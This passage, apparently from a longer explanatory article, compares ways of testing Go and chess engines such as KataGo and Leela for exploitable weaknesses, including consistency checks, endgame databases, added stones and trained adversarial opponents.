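Lan and colleagues found that their policy attacks often worked because the network relied too heavily on the last move, answering the meaningless stone when a more important move was available elsewhere. When they averaged the network's policy over two versions of the move history with different last moves, the share of games with a successful one-stone attack fell from 84 to 58 percent, and with two stones from 100 to 89 percent. The unnatural history therefore explains part of the result, but many blunders remained. The researchers acknowledge that they had no way to steer an engine into these positions.

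The test also records no mistake when the engine and the examiner both evaluate a doomed ring as safe. KataGo with 4,096 visits still lost nearly all its games to the ring adversary, so KataGo with 800 visits would be a poor examiner for rings.

### Training an opponent

The remaining method trains a program to beat a fixed engine, without using the true value. Researchers had already estimated exploitability in poker this way, but the quick approximations relied on knowledge specific to poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, replaced that knowledge with reinforcement learning and search, so the method works for many two-player games.

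Like the adversary trained against KataGo, the learning program uses the engine's own policy to choose the engine's moves during its search, and it faces an engine that searches more as training goes on. Wang and colleagues report that the program won 90 percent of games against a private replica of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

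If the players alternated colours, these win rates mean that the replica's exploitability was at least 0.40 without search and at least 0.15 with 800 visits. The true figures could be much higher, because a different opponent might do better than the trained one. The fall from 0.40 to 0.15 might mean that search made the replica harder to exploit, or that the opponent was harder to train, and we can't tell which from these two results alone.

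The same gap appeared in the attempts to repair KataGo, when an adversary trained against the May 2024 network did better against the December 2023 network than the adversary trained to beat the December network. A failed attack is even less informative, because an opponent that never wins more than half its games leaves the lower bound at 0 whether the engine plays perfectly or has a weakness that the training missed.

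### Which tests find an exploitable weakness

| Method | What stands in for the true value | What it finds | Does it show that an opponent could profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | a second position of equal value | single errors that differ between the two positions | no |
| Endgame databases | the exact result | mistake rates for any describable type with up to seven pieces | no, only that the engine gives away results |
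| Added stones | a longer search by a strong engine | single blunders | no, because the attacker must choose one of the engine's moves |
| Trained opponent | the results of games | a way of winning, which people then have to describe | yes |

Only the trained opponent has to reach its positions by legal play, so only its wins prove that an opponent can exploit the engine's misjudgments. But a win rate doesn't identify the type of position that led to the wins. Pelrine had to study the adversary's games to see that it was building rings, and the team then needed pairs of boards that differed by a single stone to show that closing the ring mattered.

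Testing those pairs is a more targeted version of adding stones, because the researchers changed only a feature they already suspected. A few well-chosen pairs can identify a type of position that the engine misjudges, while a blind search through hundreds of thousands of altered boards finds individual blunders that someone still has to sort into types.

A program can do some of the sorting. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) divided a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by ball position and collected, for each cell, the situations in which a trained agent fell furthest short of a reference player. For Go, the cells could be defined by the size of a ring and the number of liberties inside and outside it. The method would still need a reference player that judged rings correctly.

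The compute required also affects which test people can run regularly. All of Fluri and colleagues' experiments on Leela took 73.5 GPU-days, while training the ring adversary took about 2,223. The comparison is rough because the graphics cards were different, but a developer could repeat consistency checks on every new version of an engine far more easily than train a new adversary each time.
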